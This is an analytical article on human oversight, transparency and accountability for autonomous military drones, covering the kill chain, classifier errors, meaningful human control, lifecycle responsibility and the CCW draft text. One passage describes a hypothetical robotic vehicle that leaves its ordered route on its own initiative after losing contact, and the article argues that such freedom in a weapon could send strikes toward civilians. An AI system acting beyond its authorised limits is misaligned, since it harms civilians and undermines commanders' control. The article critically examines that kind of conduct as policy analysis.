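# Transparency and human oversight requirements for autonomous military drones, from development to deployment

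## What an autonomous drone decides and who needs to understand it

An autonomous military drone is an autonomous weapon system: an uncrewed aircraft that can find, choose and attack a target without a person acting at that moment. The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines such a system as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view, and governments, campaign groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) largely share it. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in which states discuss these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional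 Weapons (CCW), has since agreed on a similar definition for lethal systems, which covers weapons that can select and attack a target without an operator's intervention and can kill people by doing so. Lundgren and Wood still find this too broad, because it includes systems that attack only objects but can kill people with falling debris.

Such weapons predate the current interest in AI. By the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy could find and destroy enemy radars, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. It could home in on a radar's signal, but a drone that hunts for parked lorries has to recognise them by sight because they may transmit nothing.

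Small, cheap computers now do this on board. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. They also concluded that once it was close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks, and crashed into a wall on the way. An analyst in Washington told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

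Human oversight of an autonomous drone means that people direct it, limit it and can stop it. Transparency means that those who need information about the drone and its use can get it. Oversight depends on transparency because a commander who does not know what a drone treats as a target cannot sensibly limit where it flies.

The practical questions are easier to follow with an example, here a hypothetical loitering munition that searches for armoured vehicles. Its figures are invented and describe no real weapon. It flies for 40 minutes at 30 metres a second, covering 72 kilometres. Its software recognises 95% of the armoured vehicles it encounters and wrongly marks 2% of civilian vehicles as armoured (its false alarm rate).

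### One attack, step by step

Soldiers call the sequence from finding a target to striking it the kill chain. For a drone of this type it has six steps.

The drone first searches an area that a person entered before launch. It tracks its position by satellite navigation or by comparing the ground below with stored images; the Zaporizhzhia drone had terrain images in its memory for this purpose. People also choose the hours of the search, and if there is a radio link, they can redirect or recall the drone.

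In detection, software checks each camera frame and draws a box around anything that might matter. A box means only that something is there. An operator watching the same video may notice an object that the software missed, though the operator's attention fades over 40 minutes of watching empty fields.

Classification attaches a label, such as "armoured vehicle", and a score to the box. Many programs detect and classify in a single pass, so the two steps are not always separate in the code. Before launch, people decide which labels count as targets and how high the score must be. In flight, an operator with a video link can look at the picture and disagree with the label.

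Tracking links the boxes from one frame to the next, so that the software follows the same vehicle as it turns or passes behind trees. Tracking errors are easy to miss. For example, the box can move from a tank to a lorry overtaking it and still be labelled as a tank. An operator who has approved an attack on the tank needs to see that the box is still on the tank.

Selection is the step at which one tracked object becomes the target. In code it can be a short rule: attack the highest-scoring object that is inside the area, is labelled "armoured vehicle" and scores above 0.9. A designer can also have the software show the operator the candidate at this point and wait for an answer.

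Engagement consists of the dive and the detonation. During the dive, the drone steers to keep the target in the center of its camera image. A person may be able to break off the attack, but only while the link works and the drone has room to turn away.

### From a picture to a label and a score

To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image 200 pixels wide and 200 high has 120,000 of them, three for each pixel. The usual kind of image classifier, a neural network, is a very long formula that takes in these numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. After many layers, the network produces one number for each label it can assign.

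A last calculation turns these numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If the number for label *i* is *z*ᵢ, its score is e^*z*ᵢ divided by the sum of e^*z* over all the labels. For example, if the numbers are 4.0 for "armoured vehicle", 1.5 for "civilian vehicle" and 0.2 for "other", the scores are about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

A training program sets the parameters, rather than a programmer. Developers collect thousands of pictures that people have labeled correctly and run them through the formula. After each batch, the training program compares the scores with the labels and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this until the errors stop shrinking. The pictures can also be computer-generated. A Ukrainian drone expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned to track objects in virtual reality.

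A score of 0.91 for "armoured vehicle" measures how well the picture fits that label compared with the others on the list. It does not mean there is a 91% chance that the object is an armoured vehicle. If the picture shows a combine harvester, which appeared in none of the training pictures, the software still divides the score among the same three labels, and "armoured vehicle" may get most of it. Engineers can adjust scores to match the success rate on test pictures, but the match holds only while battlefield pictures resemble the test pictures.

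Engineers also can't tell from the parameters why the network gave a particular score. Even a network small enough to run on a drone can have millions of parameters, and usually no single one represents a gun barrel or tracks. Each visible feature is spread over many parameters that also help the network recognise other things. An engineer with the full list can recompute the score exactly and still not know whether the turret or the mud around the vehicle produced it. If most of the armoured vehicles in the training pictures stood in churned fields, the network may have learned to respond partly to the field. An engineer can check the reason line by line when the drone follows a hand-written rule, such as an instruction to attack any transmitter on certain frequencies.

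Testers would measure the invented drone's two rates, 95% of armoured vehicles marked and 2% of civilian ones, by running the software on vehicles whose identity they already knew. Raising the threshold for marking a vehicle would lower both figures, sparing more civilian vehicles but missing more armoured ones. Neither figure is the chance that a marked vehicle is armoured, which also depends on the traffic. If the drone passes 10 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, it will on average mark 9.5 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half the marks are wrong even though the software is working exactly as specified. With 20 civilian vehicles instead of 500, the expected number of false marks falls to 0.4.

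### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, time the shot and steer the final approach. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without an operator's approval. Operator-supervised weapons are a subclass of autonomous weapons, designed so that an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

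The classification depends heavily on the words "specific group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as one, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not. The invented drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, even though a person chose both the class of target and the area. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the present wording, it is uncertain whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. That wording may change, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update the directive.

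Academic writers more often speak of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system attacks unless a person stops it. In practice, the two differ when the person does nothing, because the link is jammed, or the operator is watching another screen or cannot decide. The attack then goes ahead only if the human is on the loop.

Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones. The match is imprecise because a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous in the United States if an operator picked its target beforehand. So do the many drones in Ukraine that finish an attack alone after a pilot has chosen the target, which *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses as last-mile targeting.

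A drone's level of autonomy is also hard to determine from the aircraft itself. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. A 2021 UN report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Outsiders cannot settle such questions because they lack the drones' settings and the orders given that day.

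### What the law asks of an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. Three of its rules matter most for drones. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or the harm would be excessive.

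An image classifier can help with part of the first rule, but the label "armoured vehicle" only partly matches the legal category of military objective. An armoured ambulance is protected, and so are soldiers who have climbed out of their vehicle and surrendered, though the vehicle itself looks much as it did before. No label covers proportionality, because software that recognises vehicles doesn't estimate how many people are in the house next to one, or how much destroying the vehicle would help the campaign. Someone has to make that judgement, either over video at the time or before launch, for the whole area and all 40 minutes. Wood and colleagues similarly argue that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that the context and the limits on its use usually matter far more.

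Kramer reports that some experts think militaries should one day be legally obliged to put AI in weapons, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb cannot detect what it is about to hit. This argument has some force when the alternative is an artillery barrage, but less when it is a drone with a pilot, who can also see the target and recognise a surrender. Rights groups and the Red Cross, Kramer writes, strongly oppose AI weapons without humans in the loop, and states remain divided over how much human control is enough.

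### Three audiences for transparency

A request to make a drone transparent is too vague unless it is clear who is asking. Lundgren and Wood cite earlier AI research that found explanations are "inherently contextual", meaning that a good one depends on the audience and the task. For example, an operator with ten seconds to spare cannot use a page of test statistics, while a court would need more than a coloured box on a screen.

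Before launch, a commander must be able to find out which objects the drone will treat as targets, under what conditions testers have shown it to work, how often it makes mistakes in conditions like those on the day, and what it will do if the link fails. During flight, the operator must be able to see what the drone is doing, which object it has selected, and which actions the operator can still take. The Department of Defense asks for much of this in its directive, which calls for controls that trained operators readily understand, feedback on the system's state, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

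Testers, lawyers and investigators have more time and need more detail. Testers must be able to find out what the training pictures contained, which software version they are testing, and how error rates vary with weather, terrain and camouflage. Lawyers need the test results and a description of the weapon's intended targets and use to judge whether a state could use it lawfully. Investigators need traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, software, settings and human decisions led to an outcome.

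Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could establish from the wreckage what the drone was able to select as a target, but they had to infer what it did select on 6 July. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report, says that the drone had an Nvidia computer inside and no antennas for contact with an operator, and that there were no radio signals from its group of about six drones. The memory was not encrypted, so the Ukrainian team could read the terrain images and the code, including the kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. The report still identifies the propane tanks only as the "most likely" target. A more careful military would have encrypted the memory to keep its methods from the enemy, leaving outside investigators with little beyond the missing antennas and the make of the computer. For most attacks, the force that launched the drone will hold the full record.

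Parliaments, other states and the public must be able to find out whether such weapons are in use, under which rules, who approved them and after what testing, and whom they have harmed. They do not need the source code. Of all the audiences, they currently get the least information. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies its directive to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security found no report that the United States has fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, and no direct statement from the Pentagon that it has not. In June 2026, US senator Gallego (2026) had to write to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would apply if the revised directive shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgement. Other states have no such right to ask, though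 they can press for answers at the CCW or examine the wreckage of weapons that have been used.

### The stages of a drone's life

Each of these groups needs its information at a different time, and much of it exists only if somebody recorded it earlier. The lifecycle of a drone runs through these stages:

1. Requirements: the military sets out what the drone is for, which targets it may attack and in what surroundings.
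2. Development: engineers design the aircraft and its controls, collect and label pictures, and train the classifier.
3. Testing: testers measure how the drone performs, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it.
4. Legal review: lawyers examine whether the state could lawfully use the weapon.
5. Purchase and fielding: the military buys the drone, trains its operators and releases it for real operations.
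6. Mission planning: a commander sets the area, the time, the targets and the conditions for one flight.
7. Flight and attack: the drone searches, and people supervise it as far as the link and the design allow.
8. Investigation: the military, and sometimes outsiders, establish what happened.
9. Modification: engineers change the software, the sensors or the list of targets.
10. Retirement: the military withdraws the drone from service.

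In practice, the order is less strict. Legal advice is most useful while the design can still change, and a modified drone goes back to testing, perhaps many times a year if engineers keep retraining the classifier on new pictures. Omissions are harder to fix. If nobody recorded during development which pictures trained the classifier, an investigator who suspects years later that the mud caused the error won't be able to check.

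## Dividing human control among the stages of a drone's life

Different people are in charge at each stage of a drone's life, and each decides something about the eventual attack. A state that wants people to control the drone therefore has to settle who controls what, and when. Most of the debate starts from the standard of "meaningful human control". *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. It was a central theme of the UN talks by 2014, although states there now work with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

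Roff and Moyes (2016) derive the requirement from two premises in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for those talks. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, has no substantive control.

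The invented drone could violate either premise. A soldier who launched it with no search area and no time limit would leave nearly everything to the software. Adding an approval button might not help much. On a flight past 10 armoured vehicles and 500 civilian ones, slightly more than half of the vehicles the software labels "armoured vehicle" are civilian, so an operator who approves the first one because of its label is more likely than not to hit a civilian vehicle.

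Roff and Moyes treat the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that states still have to work out what kind of control they want. They suggest four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings; a person who acts in time and can still intervene; and someone who is accountable for the result. They look for these elements before, during and after an attack. In their view, how much of each is enough is a political choice.

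### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more exact account, based on the philosophy of free will. It draws on Fischer and Ravizza's view that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a stranger needs help in the street sees the reason to act but cannot respond to it. A brainwashed person responds to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions for controlling it.

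They call the first condition tracking. The weapon's behaviour must vary with the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and with the relevant facts around it. They borrow the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which considers what would happen if the facts were different. A system tracks the presence of children at a target if it would register them if they were there and would not if they weren't. A correct result in one case is not enough. Their example is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies and gave good results, but had actually learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

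Suppose the commander launches the hypothetical drone to destroy armoured vehicles that are taking part in the fighting. The drone would track the shape of its targets fairly well but the commander's reason only in part. It would leave a civilian lorry alone about 98 times in 100. If its network had learned to respond to churned mud, it might miss a tank standing on tarmac. It would also attack an armoured ambulance, or an armoured vehicle whose crew had just climbed out and surrendered.

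The remedy can be better software or a change in where the system operates. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control on a road that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, a commander can avoid most of the situations in which the drone would go wrong by sending it only to a valley that civilians have left and where no medical unit operates.

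The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them accountable for those effects. That person need not be in control when the harm occurs. For example, a drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of an accident, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

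A large organisation can easily fail to meet this condition. The drone's engineers might know that it has never been shown a combine harvester, but assume that commanders will decide where it is safe to use. The commander might accept full responsibility for the attack, but have seen only the two headline figures, 95% and 2%, and think the drone can tell farm machinery from tanks. Everybody has done their job as they understand it, but no single person both knows the drone's limits and feels answerable for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would therefore say that the drone is outside meaningful human control.

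On their account, designers also have a duty of transparency. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will allow the right action in an emergency, and the designers must not make that check impossible or unduly difficult. Likewise, the drone's makers must tell the commander, in usable terms, which situations the software has never encountered.

An attack can meet both conditions and still be unlawful. A commander who knows that the drone cannot spare ambulances, and sends it among them anyway to gain an advantage, may satisfy both. The attack would be a crime, but it would be under human control, and the commander would clearly be to blame. This fits the purpose Veluwenkamp (2022) gives for the concept in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, which is to ensure that somebody always bears moral responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also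 leave open whose reasons the drone should track. The commander may want a bridge cleared by noon, while the lawmakers who funded the drone want no attacks near villages. Somebody has to rank those reasons and decide who may act on each.

### How early choices reach the target

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control among three groups. Developers choose the learning method, the training data and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and under what limits. Operators guide it, watch it and stop attacks that are going wrong. The article argues that operators, whom public debate tends to treat as the main safeguard, may have the least control of all because they can tire, trust the machine too readily (automation bias) or run out of time before they understand a decision.

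In the harvester example, officials first ask for a drone that finds armoured vehicles "in open country", without mentioning farms. The designers give the software three labels, none of them for farm machinery, and collect no pictures of harvesters. Testers then correctly measure a false alarm rate of 2% on cars, vans and lorries, but this figure does not cover harvesters. In August, a commander chooses a search area full of wheat. The operator sees the harvester as a dusty, box-shaped vehicle with a score of 0.91 and has ten seconds to object.

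At that point the operator can still save the driver, but only by distrusting a machine that everyone earlier in the chain has approved. Any of those people could have prevented the problem more easily, by adding a sentence to the requirements, spending another week on photography, or testing the drone on a farm.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a toolkit from the University of Southern Denmark, similarly warns senior officers that decisions others made earlier in a system's life may leave them with less power over it than they think.

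### Who decides, and what proves it

The toolkit's nine stages come from *A Framework for Human Decision-Making through the Lifecycle* (2024), a white paper from the standards arm of IEEE, the engineers' association. The stages are before development; research and development; procurement; testing; training people and fitting the system to them; political and strategic considerations; operational command; tactical use; and review, reuse or retirement. They can overlap, and testing and training continue throughout.

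The IEEE paper helps identify the technical questions that matter to law and ethics, and who is responsible at each point. The AutoPractices Project adds advice on what those people should do. It collected the views of 49 specialists through surveys, interviews and workshops, and organized them into 54 sets of practices. Eleven of these apply before development begins, more than at any other stage, and only six apply to command and use combined. Some of the specialists thought the project's definition of human agency was mainly about the moment of use, yet most of their own suggestions concerned the early stages.

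The list records what experienced people recommend, but it is not evidence that following the advice reduces wrongful attacks. The toolkit is not a statement of the law, and it covers military AI in general, including software that only advises. For an autonomous drone, it helps to separate some steps that the nine-stage model combines. For example, the toolkit suggests that states may blend legal review with testing, but a lawyer who can refuse approval does a different job from an engineer who measures error rates.

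The table below applies the advice to the ten stages of a drone's life. Many people contribute at each stage, but one of them should have to sign.

| Stage | Person responsible | Decision | Evidence that they made it properly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Senior official who sponsors the drone | Whether the military needs an autonomous weapon at all; which targets and surroundings it is for | Signed statement of intended and excluded uses, with the errors the state will accept |
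| Development | Chief engineer | Labels, training pictures, score threshold, what the operator sees and can stop | Record of where the pictures came from, what they leave out, and why the team chose each setting |
| Testing | Head of a test team independent of the maker | Whether the drone works within its limits and operators can understand and stop it | Results for each condition, including failures, tied to one software version |
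| Legal review | Military legal adviser | Whether the state could lawfully use the drone, and with which restrictions | Written opinion that names the test results and uses it relies on |
| Purchase and fielding | Procurement officer, with the head of training | Whether the delivered drone matches the tested one; who may operate it | Acceptance checks and training records |
| Mission planning | Commander who orders the flight | Area, hours and targets; whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable | Dated order with the intelligence and reasoning behind it |
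| Flight and attack | Operator, under the commander's orders | Whether to let the drone continue, redirect it or stop it | Log of what the screen showed and what the operator did |
| Investigation | Officer from outside the unit involved | What happened, why, and who must answer for it | Report that compares the flight with the earlier records |
| Modification | Engineer in charge of the change | Whether the change calls for new tests and a new legal review | List of changes and repeated test results |
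| Retirement | Official in charge of the programme | When to withdraw the drone; which data to keep | Inventory of drones and software copies, and an archive for later inquiries |

Such schemes most often turn into form-filling in the last column. *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, June 2026) warns that lifecycle language could become one more checklist, creating an appearance of responsible governance without restraining harmful use. The paper still considers documentation one of the most important tools, because it links what people assumed during planning to what happened in use. The harvester case could produce ten complete files, and a reader would find the mistake only by comparing the test report with the commander's order and noticing that nobody had tested the drone on a farm.

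Somebody therefore has to carry information between stages, in both directions. Bode (2026), who leads the AutoPractices Project and helped write that warning, has called for channels that pass on knowledge, concerns and risks across the chain of command. An operator who sees the drone mark a harvester as a target needs a way to tell the engineers before the next unit launches the same type of drone. People also need to be able to use these channels safely. The AutoPractices Project notes that documentation does not reduce risk by itself, and that people may keep quiet about what does not work if their organisation values speed over honest feedback.

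### What nobody can decide in advance

The danger of dividing control in this way is that a government could cite its requirements, its tests and its lawyer's opinion as evidence that people had controlled an attack, even if nobody had looked at the target. Several people would each have had some control, but none of them would have decided to destroy that particular target.

Roff and Moyes give the objection a legal basis. The treaty rule on precautions applies to those who "plan or decide upon an attack", and they infer that people must exercise judgement over each attack, at the lowest level where the law calls for it. On their reading, orders from a distant headquarters are not enough, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next unless a person has ordered it to. They worry that autonomy will lead people to treat a whole campaign as a single "attack", so that a commander approves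 too much at once for the approval to mean much.

The hypothetical drone destroys itself when it strikes, so it cannot attack a second target. But a commander could launch 50 of them over a district with one order and call it one attack. Roff and Moyes concede that existing law does not specify how long a single attack may last or how far apart its targets may be.

Other writers disagree about how close to the strike a person must be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe one camp, including the robotics critic Peter Asaro, that wants an operator to decide to start each attack shortly before it begins. They contrast this with the legal scholar Mark Roorda's view that NATO's existing targeting procedures can provide enough control before launch. They agree with Roorda that a person can control something from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that a procedure ensures that commanders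 understand enough to make the judgments it requires. A commander would have to assess the drone's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for closer supervision, the possibility of switching it off at once, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators.

However, many decisions can only be made early. Once a drone is in the air, nobody can add a label to its software, test it on a farm or fit it with a radio. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antennas for contact with an operator, so whoever decided on its design also decided that no person would call off the attack. Requiring human control at the last moment is of little use if the design gives the operator no way to exercise it.

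Human control over a drone includes decisions made long before an attack, but these do not necessarily replace later ones. A useful way to judge how early a decision can be made is to consider how long the facts behind it stay the same. What a tank looks like changes over years, so engineers can settle the labels used to identify tanks well in advance, provided somebody revisits them. The front line may move within days, and who is standing next to a vehicle changes in seconds.

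Proportionality depends on facts that change quickly. A designer does not know how much civilian harm to expect from a particular attack or what military advantage it would bring. The designer can program a limit, such as a ban on attacks within 200 metres of a building, but that rule would stop some proportionate attacks and allow some disproportionate ones, such as an attack on a tank beside a crowd in a field. The advantage can also change within a day, since destroying a tank that guards a bridge may matter a great deal in the morning but hardly at all once the enemy has left.

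A commander can make the judgement at launch for the whole flight only if the facts are unlikely to change before the drone strikes. During a forty-minute flight, a bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers 33 kilometres, so it can be far outside the search area at launch and beside the target at impact. In an evacuated valley with blocked roads, the same judgement may well hold until the strike.

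Three decisions therefore cannot be made at the design stage: whether the particular object is a lawful target now, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive for this attack, and whether to call the attack off because something has changed. The last moment at which each can safely be made depends on where the drone is used. Surrender is the hardest case, since it can happen in the seconds before impact and the hypothetical drone cannot recognise it. However thorough the earlier paperwork, unless a person is watching and can stop the drone, the commander must either accept that it will attack despite a surrender or use it only where surrender is very unlikely.

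### Command instead of control

Some military researchers think the search for control starts from the wrong idea. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose treating an autonomous machine more like a subordinate. They build on mission command, a practice in many Western armies in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from an earlier proposal by Kate Devitt, who suggested written directives for weapons, modelled on the instructions that patients leave for their future medical care.

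Hepworth and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on constant supervision. An enemy will try to jam or exploit any link that a drone depends on, so a drone that needs constant supervision may fail when it is most needed. Waiting for a person also sacrifices the speed that militaries want from autonomy. And armies already assign responsibility through command, so a captain answers for a platoon without controlling each soldier. Their approach has real advantages over one that assumes a perfect video link.

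Part of the argument, however, addresses a narrow version of control, because Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require this, and would accept a well-informed commander who set the right conditions beforehand. They differ more sharply over responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues hold that a chain of human decisions always leads to the launch, so a chain of responsibility is always present. The engineers who knew about the harvester and the commander who did not were both part of such a chain, but neither could have fully answered for the attack.

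It is also unclear how much of mission command a machine can take on. An earlier assessment by Robert Bunker for the Association of the United States Army found that mutual trust between commander and machine was impossible, and that shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative applied only in part. Hepworth and colleagues, drawing on recent advances in AI and an imagined mission, conclude that all of these except trust now apply, with qualifications for understanding and initiative. They add that measuring shared understanding between people and machines remains an open problem. Before the invented drone could act on "protect the bridge and spare civilians", somebody would have to translate the order into an area, a set of hours, a label and a threshold. More capable software could accept the order in words, but the commander would then need to know how it had interpreted "protect".

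Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robotic ground vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. It has orders to report with a recommendation if leaving the planned route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that would add 7%. The vehicle requests permission, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour because the commander's overall purpose was to save the soldier. The commander approves afterwards. They present this as the kind of initiative one would expect from a human team.

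For an ambulance, that may be sensible, since the detour adds a few minutes. In a weapon, the same freedom would let a drone that had lost its communications link leave its search area to pursue tanks that had moved, because the commander wanted tanks destroyed. Nobody would have checked who lived there, and approval afterwards could not undo the strike. An enemy who understood this could jam the link to draw the drone towards a village.

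## Checking which international rules apply

No treaty specifically covers a drone that leaves its search area after losing its radio link. International humanitarian law still binds the state that launched it and the people who ordered the attack, but most of the detailed guidance on autonomous weapons is in drafts, expert reports and summit declarations. Governments and campaigners tend to quote these documents in much the same tone.

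Whether a rule binds a state depends on where the rule comes from. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. Customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it, binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A report that diplomats adopt by consensus is not binding by itself, even where it contains the word "must". That "must" is only a recommendation unless it matches a duty in a treaty or customary law, in which case the duty binds because of that other source.

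### What existing law requires

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack appear in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. States also widely accept them as customary law, so they apply to a drone attack by any state. Article 36 of the protocol, on the legal review of new weapons, clearly binds only the states that have joined. Most states have, but some, including Türkiye, have not. Membership is also a poor guide to whether a state reviews its weapons in practice. In the September 2026 debate automatically transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol review their weapons effectively, while some members have no review procedure.

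None of these rules mentions explainability. The British delegate said in the same debate that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are common technical terms without a distinct legal meaning. A delegation from Utrecht University accepted that IHL has no separate rule on predictability, but argued that several IHL rules depend on predictability. Nobody can weigh expected civilian harm, or take precautions against it, without being able to foresee an attack's effects.

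By the same reasoning, a commander has a limited duty to understand the drone. Before sending the hypothetical drone over a road with 500 civilian vehicles, the commander has to know roughly how many it will mark as armoured. At the 2% rate from the tests, it would mark about 10, provided the test traffic resembled the traffic on this road. The commander usually does not need to know why the software marks a particular lorry. The reason matters when the test results may not apply, for example because the tests took place in dry fields and the drone will fly over muddy ones. Knowing whether the software reacts to turrets or to mud then helps the commander judge whether the 2% still holds.

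The CCW, the UN weapons convention, has no protocol on autonomous weapons yet. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework to which states attach protocols on particular kinds of weapon, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and five protocols.

### The draft of December 2025, stage by stage

In 2023 the convention's members asked their expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the GGE, for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group was to draft the contents first and leave open whether they would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens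 with a warning that no part of the text has consensus until all of it does.

The draft's firmest wording prohibits using a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. Under the draft, states also "shall refrain" from making, acquiring or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and for developing countermeasures.

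The wording is weaker on human control. Context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed", but states only "should" take the measures that would provide it. They should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its types of target, where and how long it operates, and the number of attacks it can make alone. They should also restrict it to military objects inside a defined perimeter and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning in flight. The commander's order for a flight of the hypothetical drone would cover most of this, and the drone can make only one attack anyway.

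Under the recommendation on deactivation, states should ensure that people can switch the weapon off in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A drone with no radio, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, could satisfy this with a timer that destroyed it after 40 minutes, even though nobody could call off its attack before then.

The draft also uses "should" for nearly all the work before deployment. States should conduct legal reviews, and review the weapon again after changes that significantly affect how it selects and attacks targets. They should test the weapon with realistic simulations and train commanders and operators, so that people understand what it can and cannot do. They should also reduce bias in the training data and automation bias among users. The only "must" that applies to designers is to take the draft's prohibitions and measures "into account", which could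 be done with very little work.

The draft uses mandatory language again for states' duties after an attack. States "must" ensure that individuals are accountable, take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may be unlawful. To support accountability, they "should" provide understandable interfaces, instructions and training. An investigator would also want records of the flight, but the draft doesn't require states to keep any.

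An interface can be understandable without explaining the system's output. For example, if a system misidentifies a combine harvester and displays a box around it with the label "armoured vehicle" and the score 0.91, the operator can easily read the display but can't tell from it why the system chose that label.

The draft's verbs can also mislead readers about the law. A state that has joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons, even though the draft says "should". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the GGE that March, asked for the words "in addition to their legal obligations" to be removed from this part of the draft, because the campaign coalition wanted the whole text to become a binding treaty.

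### How explainable is explainable enough

The words "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" were added to the draft during 2026 and do not appear in the December version. Delegations were still arguing over how strong to make them in the last week of talks, which began on 31 August.

France wanted to put "adequately" or "sufficiently" in front. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported this, and Britain asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable". The Australian delegate thought a weapon needed to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its effects within the law. Panama and Spain supported the chair's wording, and Spain's delegate called the three terms cornerstones of compliance with IHL.

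Both wordings have problems. Without a qualifier, one could argue that no drone with a neural network meets the standard, since nobody can fully explain such a network's output, and states that already use these networks were unlikely to accept that. With "adequately", the state that owns the drone would in practice decide what is adequate. Australia's version is better than "adequately" alone because it gives a purpose to test against. One can ask whether a commander would have learned from the engineers' explanation that the drone's training data contained no harvesters.

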